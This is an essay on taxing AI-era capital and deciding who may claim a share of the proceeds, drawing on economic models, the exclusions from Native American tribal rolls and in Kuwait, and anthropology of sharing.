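If *K* and *S* both equal 1, capital earns half of all income. If *S* rises to 10 while *K* stays at 1, capital earns 91%, and if *S* rises to 100, it earns 99%. That leaves at most 1% for software, so a 30% tax on software would raise at most 0.3% of output. This is why Growiec and colleagues rank a tax on AI software, such as a tax on tokens (the small units of text that AI models process and produce), as the least effective of the policies they compare. They rate it higher in the short run because ownership of AI software is more concentrated than ownership of other capital, and because the software share may rise sharply before hardware becomes scarce. For some years, the tax could therefore reduce inequality more than a capital tax would.

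The long-run result holds only if software keeps growing faster than hardware. Yet Growiec and colleagues also assume that capital and thinking eventually grow at the same rate, which in the formula above would fix capital's share below 100% and leave the rest for software. They also assume that each ingredient earns roughly what it contributes. A company with the only really good model could charge far more than that for as long as it had no serious rival. So the case for ignoring software as a source of revenue is strong if many companies can supply it and weak if only one or two can.

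### Tax spending first, then take a harvest

Korinek and Lockwood begin with the cost of each tax to the economy. They expect governments to rely first on consumption taxes, such as a sales tax or the value-added tax (VAT) that most rich countries already have, because these don't discourage saving. With a constant 25% sales tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. Someone who saves the $100 for a year at 5% interest can then buy $84 worth, so she still earns 5%. A 40% tax on her interest would cut her return to 3%, and she might save less, which would leave the economy with fewer machines.

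A consumption tax also reaches existing wealth, because people pay the tax when they spend that wealth. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a single 20% levy on existing wealth. If wages disappeared, the levy on wealth would remain. In their model of an economy without labor, a government could set the tax as high as it liked, distribute the proceeds equally, and make everyone's consumption nearly equal without slowing growth. Real governments would face evasion, administrative costs and people making things at home to avoid the tax. When these problems limit the rate, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital income is worthwhile. Raising all current US tax revenue, about 25% of GDP, from consumption alone would require a rate of about 37.5%.

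The weakness of a tax on spending is that the revenue can arrive too late. An owner who reinvests nearly all her income pays very little until she or her heirs spend it, while the people who depend on the revenue need money every month. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell adds that the rich may postpone their spending to years when the tax is low, unless the government can commit to keeping it constant.

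In the next, more extreme stage, AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, hold the capital and reinvest almost all the output in more AI. Hardly any human spending is left to tax, so the government has to tax the capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat this tax as a harvest in which people take a fraction *τ* of the AI capital stock each year, including that year's output, and the rest keeps growing. A bigger harvest gives people more to live on now but leaves a smaller stock next year.

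Let *β* be the weight that people give to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, then the best *τ* is the one that maximizes

ln *τ* + [*β* / (1 − *β*)] × ln(1 − *τ*).

The solution is *τ* = 1 − *β*. Economists often put the human discount rate at about 4% a year, which makes *β* about 0.96 and the harvest about 4% of the stock.

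The growth rate of AI doesn't affect the answer because the logarithm makes two effects cancel out. Fast growth is a reason to leave more capital in place, but also a reason to take more now, since people will be much richer later. In a footnote, Korinek and Lockwood try a version in which people care more about evening out their consumption over time. The best rate is then about 11% if capital grows by 20% a year before the harvest, and the same formula gives 20% if it grows by 50%. With 20% growth, an 11% harvest pays nearly three times as much as a 4% harvest in the first year, but less after about fourteen years. The 4% figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for very patient recipients, but too low for people who have just lost their wages.

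The model also assumes that the government can collect from whoever owns all the capital. This is its hardest assumption to accept, because people who no longer worked would have little leverage over such an owner.

### Why the economists disagree about token and capital taxes

Korinek and Lockwood recommend token taxes for the first stage, but Growiec and colleagues rank them last. Much of this disagreement arises because they would tax different things. Suppose a family pays $100 for an AI tutor, of which $95 covers chips, buildings and electricity and $5 goes to the owner of the software. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the whole $100, as a sales tax does. In Growiec and colleagues' model, the AI tax falls only on the $5. As software gets cheaper relative to hardware, that $5 shrinks, even if the family's total bill stays the same.

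Korinek and Lockwood would also exempt tokens that businesses use, because taxing a tool discourages firms from using it. With that exemption, the tax would miss most of the AI that does people's jobs, unless it were part of a general VAT. A general VAT would tax the AI used to provide a haircut or make a loaf of bread when a consumer buys one.

Korinek and Lockwood treat capital taxes as a fallback in the first stage because savers respond to lower returns. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving out of their model and study income inequality, so in their model a capital tax raises equality without reducing growth. But a capital tax could reduce growth a lot. Trammell notes that where machines build machines, lower saving permanently reduces the growth rate. If a tax cut growth from 10% to 8% a year, output after twenty years would be about 30% lower. Even so, recipients with no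 other income would be better off with two fifths of the smaller economy than with a tenth of the larger one.

They also make different assumptions about technology. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024) treats compute and robots as a single kind of machine that can multiply without any lasting bottleneck, and Korinek's model with Lockwood also has one kind of reproducible capital. With only one kind of capital, there is no reason to tax chips more heavily than anything else. Growiec and colleagues separate software from hardware, which makes hardware the obvious thing to tax.

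Growiec and colleagues are the better guide to where income would end up, and Korinek and Lockwood to the cost of collecting it. Together they favor taxing consumption, including AI services, while people still do most of the spending, and preparing to tax physical capital before that changes. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), an earlier note by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, also offers a case for taxing AI itself in the meantime. It finds that such a tax becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones.

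Taxing tokens is a poor way to do it, though. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US bill that would use an excise tax on tokens to pay for housing, infrastructure and the care of children and the elderly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) collects objections to this kind of tax, several from the writer Dave Friedman. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they can reduce the count without doing less business. The price per token has also been falling roughly two-hundredfold a year. A tax of 10 cents on a batch of tokens that sells for a dollar is a 10% tax. A year later the batch would sell for half a cent, and the same 10-cent tax would be twenty times the price. *Position* (2026) is in favor of token taxes and outlines a three-stage audit to enforce them. The audit might deal with the counting but not with the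 falling price. Taxing a percentage of the companies' revenue avoids both problems.

### Capital that moves and owners who live abroad

Capital can leave a country more easily than people can, and Trammell expects full automation to make this worse. A data center can't move, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere, and when capital grows quickly, new investment soon exceeds the existing stock. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, she needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the other, and at a 100% return she needs a year. Investors today also have to build where the skilled workers are, but a factory without workers could be built almost anywhere, perhaps eventually in international waters or space.

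Trammell proposes that countries agree on a tax, though he admits that this may get harder. A tax haven's economy is small today because its population is small. If production needed only capital, a haven that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Land and minerals can't be moved abroad, but they account for only about 5% of the world's income, and a tax on them can't raise more than they earn.

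Even if capital stays in the country, companies can pay far less than the statutory tax rate. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with a statutory rate of 21%. Part of that gap is deliberate, because governments let companies deduct investment to avoid discouraging it, and these companies are investing on a huge scale. But a tax with such deductions would raise very little from an economy that reinvested almost everything.

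For most countries, the AI's owners are abroad from the start. Wossnig simulates a country like the United Kingdom that runs on a foreign company's AI. The company charges British firms a license fee well above its costs, and about 13% of British output leaves the country every year. British corporate tax collects almost none of this because firms deduct the fee as an expense. A 15% tax on robots raises 1.5% of output but also leaves the fee untaxed. A 10% levy on AI revenue earned in Britain raises 3.7% of output, and a 30% tax on the fee leaving the country raises about 4%.

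These taxes also affect who owns the country's capital. If nobody taxes the fee, the foreign company uses the money to buy British assets and ends up with about 69% of the capital. The levy on AI revenue reduces that share to 51%. The tax on the fee as it leaves the country reduces it to 40% if the government hands the proceeds to residents.

Wossnig chose the size of the fee rather than estimating it, and in the main version of the model foreigners can spend their income only on British assets, which exaggerates the takeover. Existing tax treaties would also cap the tax on the fee well below 30%. The ranking of the taxes is therefore more believable than the amounts, but the ranking depends on the software company keeping its power to overcharge, and Growiec and colleagues expect that power to fade. If they are right, the income leaving Britain would go to the owners of the chips and robots,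 and Britain could tax the machines located there.

The United States, by contrast, is home to its AI companies and can reach their profits by taxing their resident owners, but heavy taxes might lead the companies to do business elsewhere. Taxes on capital and its owners suit a country that hosts the companies, while a revenue levy suits one that imports its AI.

### Holding shares instead of collecting a tax

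A government that owned 40% of every company would be entitled to 40% of the profits, the same as from a 40% profit tax. Shares have an advantage when companies move, because a shareholder in the parent company has a claim on its profits wherever it earns them, while a tax on data centers raises nothing from those a company builds abroad. But founders can still avoid sharing profits with the government by starting their next venture as a new company in which it owns no shares, or by shifting profits to an affiliate they control.

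Another advantage of collecting the tax in shares is that nobody has to value the company, because 2% of the shares is 2% of the company whatever it is worth. To collect 4% of the capital stock in cash every year, a tax office would have to know what that capital is worth, and much of the value of an AI company lies in technology that it keeps secret. Private companies, which have no daily share price, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, according to Trammell. A tax paid in shares also collects from companies that have never made a profit but that investors expect to become very profitable. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, argue for such a tax, which would make the public a co-owner of AI.

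The government would still have to buy the shares or take them. If it buys them at the market price, it needs money first, and on average it earns only what any other investor would. If it takes them without paying, it is taxing wealth that people have already accumulated. Korinek and Lockwood point out that such a levy doesn't discourage investment already made, but investors who fear another one may invest less. They suggest that governments build up public funds and spread the ownership of AI companies (universal basic capital) before wages collapse. Shares bought beforehand would act as insurance, because they would pay most if AI took most of the income.

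Whichever method a government uses, it can take some of the return on capital without slowing growth. Suppose investors would have built a chip plant for a return of 8%, and it earns 20%. The 8% is the normal return, and economists call the other 12 points a rent. The plant would still be worth building if the government taxed away the whole rent, but if the tax cut into the 8%, investors wouldn't build the next one. Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily at every stage, including profits that come from a lack of competition.

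However, rents are hard to recognize after the fact. If investors put $10 million into each of ten startups, nine fail, and the tenth ends up worth $110 million, they have earned 10% overall. A tax office that looked only at the tenth would see a large rent, and taxing it by more than $10 million would turn the whole investment into a loss.

A cash-flow tax avoids this in principle. The company deducts its whole investment at once, gets no deduction for interest, and pays tax on later receipts. At a rate of 40%, the government in effect puts up 40% of the money and takes 40% of the proceeds, as a silent partner would. It gains from rents and roughly breaks even on ordinary investments. But it also has to share the losses. That would mean paying the nine startups that failed, which few legislatures would want to defend to voters.

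### One economy in numbers

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers earn 10 and owners of capital earn 90, of which 5 comes from land and natural resources. The capital stock, measured when the output is due, is worth 400.

| Source | Base | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 40% tax on wages | 10 | 4 |
| 40% tax on capital income | 90 | 36 |
| The same tax, with half the capital out of reach | 45 | 18 |
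| 4% harvest of the capital stock | 400 | 16 |
| 37.5% consumption tax, if people consume 60 | 60 | 22.5 |
| The same tax, if owners reinvest more and people consume 30 | 30 | 11.3 |
| 100% tax on land and natural resources | 5 | 5 |

Before any avoidance, a 4% harvest would raise 16, nearly 18% of capital income, and an 11% harvest would raise 44, almost half of it. Owners would avoid some of the tax, though. If they responded as Wossnig assumes, based on studies of today's wealth taxes, about 8% of the capital would go abroad and owners would shelter 3% of the rest, so the 4% harvest would raise about 14. If Trammell is right about mobile capital, the loss would be greater.

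In today's US economy, which produces about $96,000 per person, the full capital tax would raise 36% of output, or about $35,000 per person, and the 4% harvest would raise 16%, or about $15,000. American taxes already take about 25% of output to pay for schools, courts, the army and existing pensions. If that spending kept the same share, the full capital tax would leave 11% of output for households, or about $10,600 per person. The 4% harvest wouldn't cover even the existing spending. The same percentages would provide more money per person in a richer economy, where many public services might also cost less to run. Whether households would have enough to live on therefore depends at least as much on growth as on the tax rate.

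Suppose the economy consists of two people, one with an income of 10 and the other with 90. A 40% tax takes 4 from the first and 36 from the second, and each gets back half of the 40. They end up with 26 and 74, which shrinks the gap between them from 80 to 48. If half of the richer person's income can't be taxed, the tax raises only 22, and they end up with 17 and 83.

The richer person still owns the machines, so the government has to tax her again every year, and she has a reason to lobby against it. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to press for payouts that grow more slowly than capital income. Suppose her income doubles to 180 while the other person's stays at 10. If the tax remains at 40%, he ends up with 44 and she ends up with 146. If she persuades the government to freeze the payout at 20 each and cut the tax to match, he ends up with 28 and she ends up with 162. His income has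 still risen from 26 to 28, so he may not notice that he would have had 16 more at the old tax rate.

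## Deciding who has a claim

Splitting the tax revenue between two people was easy because nobody disputed who they were. When a country pays a dividend to millions, somebody has to decide who goes on the list of recipients.

When people live on wages, they mostly don't need anyone to decide who has a claim, because each employer hires separately and a cook turned down by one café can try the next. The labor market has never been fully open, since governments decide who may enter a country and work there. In an interview published as *On the New Politics of Distribution* (Loher, Piart and colleagues, 2016), the anthropologist James Ferguson pointed out that the fiercest recent xenophobic violence in South Africa came from anger at foreigners for taking jobs. But a migrant without papers can often find work that pays cash, whereas a fund that pays only the people on its list will give him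 nothing.

### Possible grounds

A government could keep basing claims on work by paying people according to their past earnings, as many public pensions do. That might be a decent way to treat a bookkeeper who loses her job at fifty, but her daughter may never get the chance to build up an earnings record.

Allocating by need would cover the daughter, but it doesn't settle whose needs count. American food aid, for example, goes mainly to hungry people in Ohio rather than to hungrier people in Malawi. Ferguson notes in Antipode's *Book Review Symposium* that a state can't apply a means test unless it knows what people earn. Rich countries have this information, but after a collapse in wages the test would mostly separate the owners of capital from everyone else, which a tax on capital does anyway.

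Families share income without forms or offices. In southern Africa, for example, one pension often supports several relatives. But a family can share only what its members receive, so a family in which nobody has a wage or an asset needs some other claim before it has anything to share.

Citizenship has the advantage that most governments already keep a register of citizens, and citizens can vote out the people who run the fund. But it leaves out foreigners who have lived in the country for thirty years and includes emigrants who left thirty years ago. A residence rule would include those foreigners and leave out the emigrants. Residence is also harder for a government to deny, because someone who lives in Leeds can usually prove it. However, a generous payment to residents would attract newcomers, each of whom would reduce everyone else's share, giving existing residents a reason to close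 the border.

The newest proposed ground for a claim is having contributed to the knowledge that AI companies used to train their models. The technologist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl argue that companies should pay people for their data as a kind of labor. So far the money has gone to a few rights holders. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. Payment by individual contribution would favor people who have written a lot in English and give nothing to a newborn or to a farmer who has never been online. One could reasonably answer that the farmer's taxes helped pay for the schools that taught the writers to read, but then the claim belongs to everybody.

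### Ferguson's rightful share

In *Give a Man a Fish*, Ferguson (2015) defends a claim of this broader kind. He borrows its main premise from the nineteenth-century Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin. People today produce far more than their great-grandparents did because they inherited machines, knowledge and institutions, not because they work harder. Earlier generations built this apparatus, often suffering terribly in the process. If everyone is an heir to it, its present owners can't be entitled to everything it produces, and each person is due a share of the output. Ferguson leaves the size of that share to politics.

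A payment of this kind is like a shareholder's dividend, which nobody expects the shareholder to have worked for or to be grateful for. In a 2018 radio interview, KGOU's *"Give a Man a Fish" Author Discusses Wealth Distribution And Poverty*, Ferguson said that gifts to the poor often leave them feeling devalued because they can't give anything back. An owner can also demand to see the accounts, while someone who lives on charity may be afraid to ask.

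Ferguson found people making this argument in Namibia, where campaigners said the country's diamonds and uranium belonged to its people, so every Namibian should get a small monthly payment as a share of the wealth. In South Africa, more than 30% of the population received government grants when he wrote, and no record of contributions was needed to qualify. Ferguson told Loher and colleagues that such support hadn't made people passive. He said South Africans protested every day over failures in basic services because they had come to expect something from the state.

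This evidence shows that a large state can pay millions of people who have no work record and that some campaigners think of the money as a share, but not that this idea caused the payments. South Africa rejected a universal basic income in the early 2000s, and its grants went to the old, the disabled and people caring for children. Ferguson expected the system to gradually become universal. He was partly right, because the government introduced a small grant for unemployed adults during the pandemic in 2020 and has repeatedly extended it.

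Many of the people who would gain from a rightful share don't believe in it. *Labour, laziness and distribution* (Dawson and Fouksman, 2020) reports on a year of fieldwork among unemployed and barely employed young people in Zandspruit, an informal settlement near Johannesburg. When the researchers asked one discussion group about extending the child support grant from age 18 to 23, all but one of the young men opposed it. They worried that other people, but never themselves, would spend the money on drink or stop looking for work, and they wanted jobs or training instead. The one who disagreed said that black South Africans "deserve to live better because South Africa is rich", which is close to Ferguson's argument. This was a single settlement in a country where a job was still the normal route to adulthood, and attitudes could change if hardly anyone had a job. But a government that introduced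 a share now would have to persuade many of its recipients that they were entitled to it.

In *Give James Ferguson a fish*, Nilsen (2021) makes a more basic criticism. He argues that Ferguson describes a world of mass unemployment without analyzing the power relations that produced it, and that this leads him to a deeply flawed argument about welfare. Nilsen would prefer a socialist form of welfare. His objection is strong against anyone who hopes that people will receive their share because they deserve it. The owners of the machines could accept the whole argument about inheritance and still refuse to pay, since a good argument gives recipients no power to make them. Ferguson himself told interviewers that an egalitarian result was highly unlikely.

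The rightful share still works as a justification, though. It covers people who have never worked, without requiring them to prove that they are poor. An owner might object that everyone inherited the same knowledge and only a few people built anything with it. That is a reason to let founders keep a good deal, but hardly everything, and it gets weaker as machines do more of the building.

### Presence instead of membership

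An owner's share has to belong to somebody in particular, so Ferguson's argument still needs a list of members. This troubled him because he thought most of the poorest people in South Africa were probably Zimbabweans, Mozambicans and other foreigners. In *Presence and Social Obligation* (2021), he proposed basing claims on presence instead. *Being here*, from Prickly Paradigm Press, describes presence as living among other people and sharing their space, infrastructure and vulnerabilities. Ferguson took the idea partly from foragers, among whom anyone in the camp can claim some of the meat that hunters bring back.

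Modern states sometimes act this way already. Children of undocumented immigrants attend American public schools because keeping them out would help nobody, and a vaccination campaign has to cover everyone who could catch the disease. Some officials in South Africa's social development ministry told Ferguson that they would rather not worry about who was a citizen.

These examples support access to schools and clinics better than they support cash payments. A neighbor's unvaccinated child can make yours ill, but if the neighbor gets no dividend, most of the harm falls on her and her family. Ferguson also recognized that if presence creates a claim, people who oppose immigration have a reason to build walls, since it is much harder to refuse someone who has already arrived. In his reply to Antipode's reviewers, he called the politics of presence much more aspirational than actual.

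### The motive to shorten the list

If a fund divides a fixed sum *R* equally among *n* people, each gets *R*/*n*. Removing a fraction *f* of them raises everyone else's share by

*f* / (1 − *f*).

Removing a tenth of the members raises the other shares by 11%, and removing a quarter raises them by a third.

The motive to exclude people is strongest in a small, rich group. If 1,000 people each receive $50,000 a year, removing 100 of them gives each of the others about $5,600 more. In a country of 340 million with a dividend of $10,600, removing a million people would give each of the others only $31 more. Voters in a large country would gain much more from excluding a whole category, such as everyone born abroad.

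Native American nations offer the closest test. A 1988 federal law lets them pay casino profits to their members per head. In *Dismembered* (2017), David Wilkins and Shelly Hulse Wilkins found that nearly eighty nations had removed people from their membership rolls, and that the practice had spread since the 1990s, as casinos grew. The Redding Rancheria in California removed 76 people in 2004, about a quarter of its members, even though DNA tests supported their descent from an original member. The Pechanga Band, whose payments to each adult reportedly exceeded $100,000 a year, removed a large family in 2006, although an anthropologist the band had hired had concluded that the family's ancestor belonged.

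Leaders of these nations deny acting out of greed and say they were enforcing their constitutions. Casino money may also have attracted doubtful applicants, which would be a legitimate reason to check the rolls. And some cases don't fit the financial explanation. The Cherokee Nation, which pays no regular casino dividend, voted in 2007 to exclude about 2,800 descendants of people whom Cherokees had enslaved. That dispute was largely about race and ancestry. The Federated Indians of Graton Rancheria own one of California's largest casinos, yet they amended their constitution to protect members from disenrollment. Family feuds and struggles over tribal office matter too. So per-head payments are neither necessary nor sufficient for a purge, but they give whichever faction controls the roll much more to gain.

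### Kuwait

Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of far more people. It doesn't pay an equal dividend, but its oil money funds public jobs and services for citizens. About 1.5 million of its 4.5 million residents are citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026).

Kuwait stripped more than 50,000 people of citizenship between September 2024 and April 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026). *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2193 people in latest nationality review drive*, from The Truth International, a less established outlet, puts the total at over 71,000 since March 2024, not counting spouses and descendants who may lose their citizenship as a result. Including these relatives, 250,000 to 300,000 people, or nearly one Kuwaiti in five, have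 been or could be affected, according to an academic's estimate in *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026), published by the campaign group ADHRB. The withdrawals have continued, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported the latest on December 6.

Kuwait's government says it is cracking down on forgery and fraud, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). The Gulf Centre for Human Rights reports that the government also presents its new nationality law as a way to modernize the rules and protect national identity. Some people may well have lied to get citizenship, but fraud can't explain all of the removals. WJWC's *Kuwait’s citizenship revocation crisis*, which comes from a campaign group, reports that the government abolished citizenship through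 marriage and applied the change retroactively, so thousands of women lost a status they had gained under the earlier rules. Others who lost citizenship had received it for their achievements, including a surgeon who patented a knee-replacement technique.

Money may not have been the motive either. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait is stripping its people of citizenship at an unprecedented rate* traces the campaign to a nativist movement that arose after the Iraqi invasion of 1990, when naturalized citizens gained more electoral rights. The government also promised that women who lost citizenship they had gained through marriage would keep their social benefits, which makes little sense if the aim was to save money. Even so, anyone designing a dividend should worry about how easily the government removed people's citizenship. The emir had suspended parliament in May 2024, and the people affected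 had few ways to appeal.

### People outside the country

Even a fair national list would leave out most of the people whose wages could fall. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China had 15%. Nearly four fifths of the world's people live in neither country. A call-center worker in Manila could lose her job to a model that runs in Virginia and makes money for shareholders in California. She would get nothing from an American dividend, whether it went to citizens or residents.

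Under Ferguson's argument about inheritance, she has a claim because people all over the world built the productive apparatus he describes, and many of them suffered for it. Contribution to the training data also gives her a claim, but she has no one to enforce it.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that AI developers sign a binding commitment to give away part of any extreme profits, before anyone knows which firm will make them. In its illustrative schedule, a firm pays 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A firm with profits of 2% of world output, about $2.4 trillion today, would owe roughly $250 billion a year, or about $30 for each person on Earth. The courts of the company's home country could enforce the contract, so if the company were American, the woman in Manila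 would depend on American judges to enforce it and on the American government to let the money leave.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed a global resources dividend, in which governments would pay into a fund for the world's poor according to the natural resources they use or sell. Other countries would impose trade duties on any government that refused. This might work against a small country, but few governments would want a trade war with the country that hosts the AI their hospitals and banks run on.

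Precedents for sharing income between countries are discouraging. A 1982 UN treaty declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and set up an authority to share the proceeds. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up US permits for seabed mining. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that countries where the largest multinationals have customers should be able to tax part of those companies' profits, but the treaty to carry this out can't take effect without the United States.

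A country that imports AI can act alone, for instance with the levy on local AI revenue that Wossnig simulated, but it risks retaliation. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Taiwan and the Netherlands could bargain harder because AI companies need their chips and chipmaking machines. Most countries have nothing comparable to withhold and would have to rely on other countries' goodwill. If the United States gave at the main aid donors' current rate, it would give about $14 a year for each person outside the country.

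### Rules that protect a place on the list

An assessor should first check whether people qualify for a share through facts a clerk can verify, such as birth or a fixed period of residence, or need an official's approval. A waiting period of a year or so would discourage people from moving just for the money, though new arrivals would still need schools and clinics in the meantime. After the waiting period, newcomers should receive the same share as everyone else. Alaska originally planned to pay $50 for each year of residence since statehood in 1959, so someone who had lived there since then would have received $1,050 and a recent arrival $50. The US Supreme Court struck down the plan in 1982.

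Removing a member should be much harder than admitting one. A good rule would let the government remove a member only within a few years of her joining, and only if it proved that she personally committed serious fraud. Her children would keep their places. Kuwait's law, by contrast, lets the authorities withdraw citizenship for actions they consider harmful to national interests, which could mean almost anything. It would also help to return a removed member's share to the fund's capital for ten years, so that the people who voted her out would gain very little from it.

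Finally, she needs a court that neither the managers of the list nor the remaining recipients control, and her payments should continue until it rules. In Kuwait, the doctrine of "acts of sovereignty" has kept judges from reviewing these decisions, WJWC reports. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids arbitrary deprivation of nationality, as ECDHR's *Citizenship Revocation in Kuwait* points out, but it doesn't provide a court to enforce this. In the United States, a 1978 Supreme Court decision leaves most disputes over tribal membership to the nations, which makes the independence of their courts important. The Grand Ronde tribes' court of appeals in Oregon was independent enough in 2016 to overturn the disenrollment of 66 people. The descendants of people enslaved by the Cherokee won in federal court in 2017 because the Cherokee Nation had promised them citizenship rights in an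 1866 treaty with the United States, and tribal voters couldn't repeal that treaty.

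## Sharing, gifts and pools run by their members

A national dividend needs a list of recipients, clerks to maintain it and courts to stop the clerks from abusing their power. Many people share resources without any of these. Hunters divide an antelope on the spot, a nurse sends part of her pay to her mother, and villagers run a pasture by rules they made themselves. If arrangements like these could support a whole society, it would matter much less who controls the pool.

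In *Stone Age Economics* (1972), the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins sorted exchanges by what the giver expects back. In generalized reciprocity, the giver keeps no accounts and doesn't stop if nothing comes back, as when a mother feeds her son. In balanced reciprocity, people return something of similar value fairly soon. For example, two farmers help each other with the harvest, and the help ends if one stops turning up. In negative reciprocity, each side tries to get as much as it can for as little as possible, by haggling, cheating or theft.

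Sahlins thought that social distance largely determines which kind of reciprocity people practice. They give freely at home, expect a fair return from other villagers, and drive a hard bargain with outsiders. He was describing societies without a state, but the pattern is discouraging for people without wages anywhere. They have little to offer in a balanced exchange and less in a hard bargain, so they would need the owners of machines, who are mostly strangers to them, to give to them as freely as people give at home.

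### Why a Hadza hunter can't keep his meat

The Hadza of northern Tanzania and the !Kung of the Kalahari came close to having societies where people ate without having earned it. The anthropologist James Woodburn compared them with other foragers in "Egalitarian Societies" (1982). When a Hadza hunter brought a large animal into camp, the others took shares by right, and nobody recorded what they owed him. Woodburn had estimated in the 1960s that perhaps half of the men failed to kill a single large animal in a year. Those men still ate meat, and the best hunters gave away far more than they got back.

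Nicolas Peterson, who worked with Aboriginal Australians, named this practice demand sharing in a 1993 article. The recipient asks, and the holder can't decently refuse. Peterson saw some convenience in this for the holder, who can give to whoever asks instead of working out which of his many relatives he owes. He also noticed that people hid things they didn't want to share.

A dead giraffe is hard to hide and rots before one family can eat it, so the hunter loses little by giving most of it away. Mockery keeps him from becoming arrogant. When the anthropologist Richard Lee bought a huge ox for a !Kung Christmas feast, people told him for days that it was a bag of bones. They later explained that they insult every hunter's meat because a young man who kills a lot of game may start to think of himself as a chief. Woodburn added that people could leave a camp whenever they liked and still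 feed themselves, so they could walk away from anyone who tried to order them around. Every man also owned weapons that could kill a bully while he slept.

A data center meets almost none of these conditions. Neighbors can't see its output, which leaves by cable. Computing power doesn't spoil, and an owner with more than she needs can sell it or use it to design more chips. People can't go to her and ask for some, because she lives behind a gate and has never met them. Millions of strangers may insult her online, but she can still have dinner with friends who admire her. People who live on what her machines produce can't walk away and gather their own food.

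Publishing accounts would make the output more visible, but visibility seems to matter mainly when people can also ask for a share. The !Kung changed once they had possessions they could store. The archaeologist John Yellen reported in 1990 that, as families acquired livestock and money, they built their huts farther apart, stopped facing their entrances toward each other, and began keeping goods in locked trunks.

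### Fairness toward strangers

Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested how people treat someone who can't ask them for anything. Their experiments, published in *Science* in 2010, covered 15 societies, including the Hadza, Fijian villagers, workers in Accra and residents of a small town in Missouri. In the simplest experiment, one person received about a day's local wages and decided how much to give an anonymous member of the same community. In another, the recipient could reject the offer, and then neither got anything. In a third, an onlooker could pay to fine a stingy giver.

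Average gifts in the simplest game ranged from 26% to 47% of the money. They were larger in societies where people bought more of their food, and usually larger among followers of a world religion such as Islam or Christianity. In the statistical model, predicted gifts were about 23 percentage points higher in a society that followed a world religion and bought all its food than in one that did neither. People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers at their own expense.

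The Hadza, who bought almost none of their food, made some of the lowest offers. They also share meat constantly, which would fit with their low offers if they share because others can see the meat and ask for it.

These results are more encouraging than Sahlins's scheme because they suggest that people can learn to be fair to someone they will never identify. They don't prove that markets teach this, since people who already trust each other may find it easier to trade. The experiments also didn't involve real outsiders or more than a day's pay, so they are weak evidence that people would support millions of others every year.

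### Living on relatives

Millions of people in southern Africa already live without wages of their own, partly by making claims on relatives who have some income. Ferguson calls this effort "distributive labor". For example, a mother visits her employed son in the city to show affection, remind him of her needs, and leave with some of his pay. Keeping up such a relationship can take as much effort as a job, and it is a sensible use of time for someone who can't find one.

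The direction of support has partly reversed. Men in the mines used to send money home to women and old people in the countryside, but many unemployed men now depend on a mother's pension or a child's grant. How much this money helps the rest of the family can depend on who receives it. The economist Esther Duflo found in 2003 that South African girls were better nourished when a grandmother living with them received a pension, but she found no such effect when the pensioner was a grandfather. Ferguson thinks many of the poor might prefer an equal payment from the state to dependence on whichever relative happens to have money.

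Pressure to share with relatives can also reduce the giver's own income. In an experiment in rural Kenya, Pamela Jakiela and Owen Ozier (2016) found that some women accepted lower expected earnings in order to hide how much money they had received. The women behaved as if others would take a little over 4% of any income that was visible to them, and nearly twice that when relatives were in the room.

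As wages disappeared, more families would have no earner. Suppose someone can turn to ten adult relatives, and each is as likely to work as any other adult, whether or not the others do. If 40% of adults work, the chance that none of the ten has a wage is less than 1%. It rises to 35% if 10% of adults work, and to 90% if 1% do. For many real families the chance would be higher, because jobs cluster in some families. Relatives can help each other through one person's bad year, but they can't insure each other against an event that happens to all of them. They could still share pensions or dividends, but then the state would be providing the income.

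Claims on richer neighbors have a different problem, which is that the richer neighbor may set the terms. Eyre (2023), in *Concerning distributive labour*, asks who benefits from the effort of making such claims. He spent 17 months among dairy farmers in a Tanzanian village, where more than a third of the households he surveyed had a cow on loan. Normally the borrower keeps the first calf and the owner gets the second. But a desperate borrower may have to give the owner the first calf, and an owner who sees that a cow gives a lot of milk may claim to need it back.

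One of the farmers, Mwakambako, got his first loan after helping a rich neighbor walk two cows to the next district, more than a day away. He got a later one from a man whose flour mill he had helped run as a boy. These loans spread cows widely, but people who could make themselves useful got them more easily. If a self-driving truck had carried the cows and the mill had run without help, Mwakambako would have had a much weaker claim to either loan.

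### How gifts make followers

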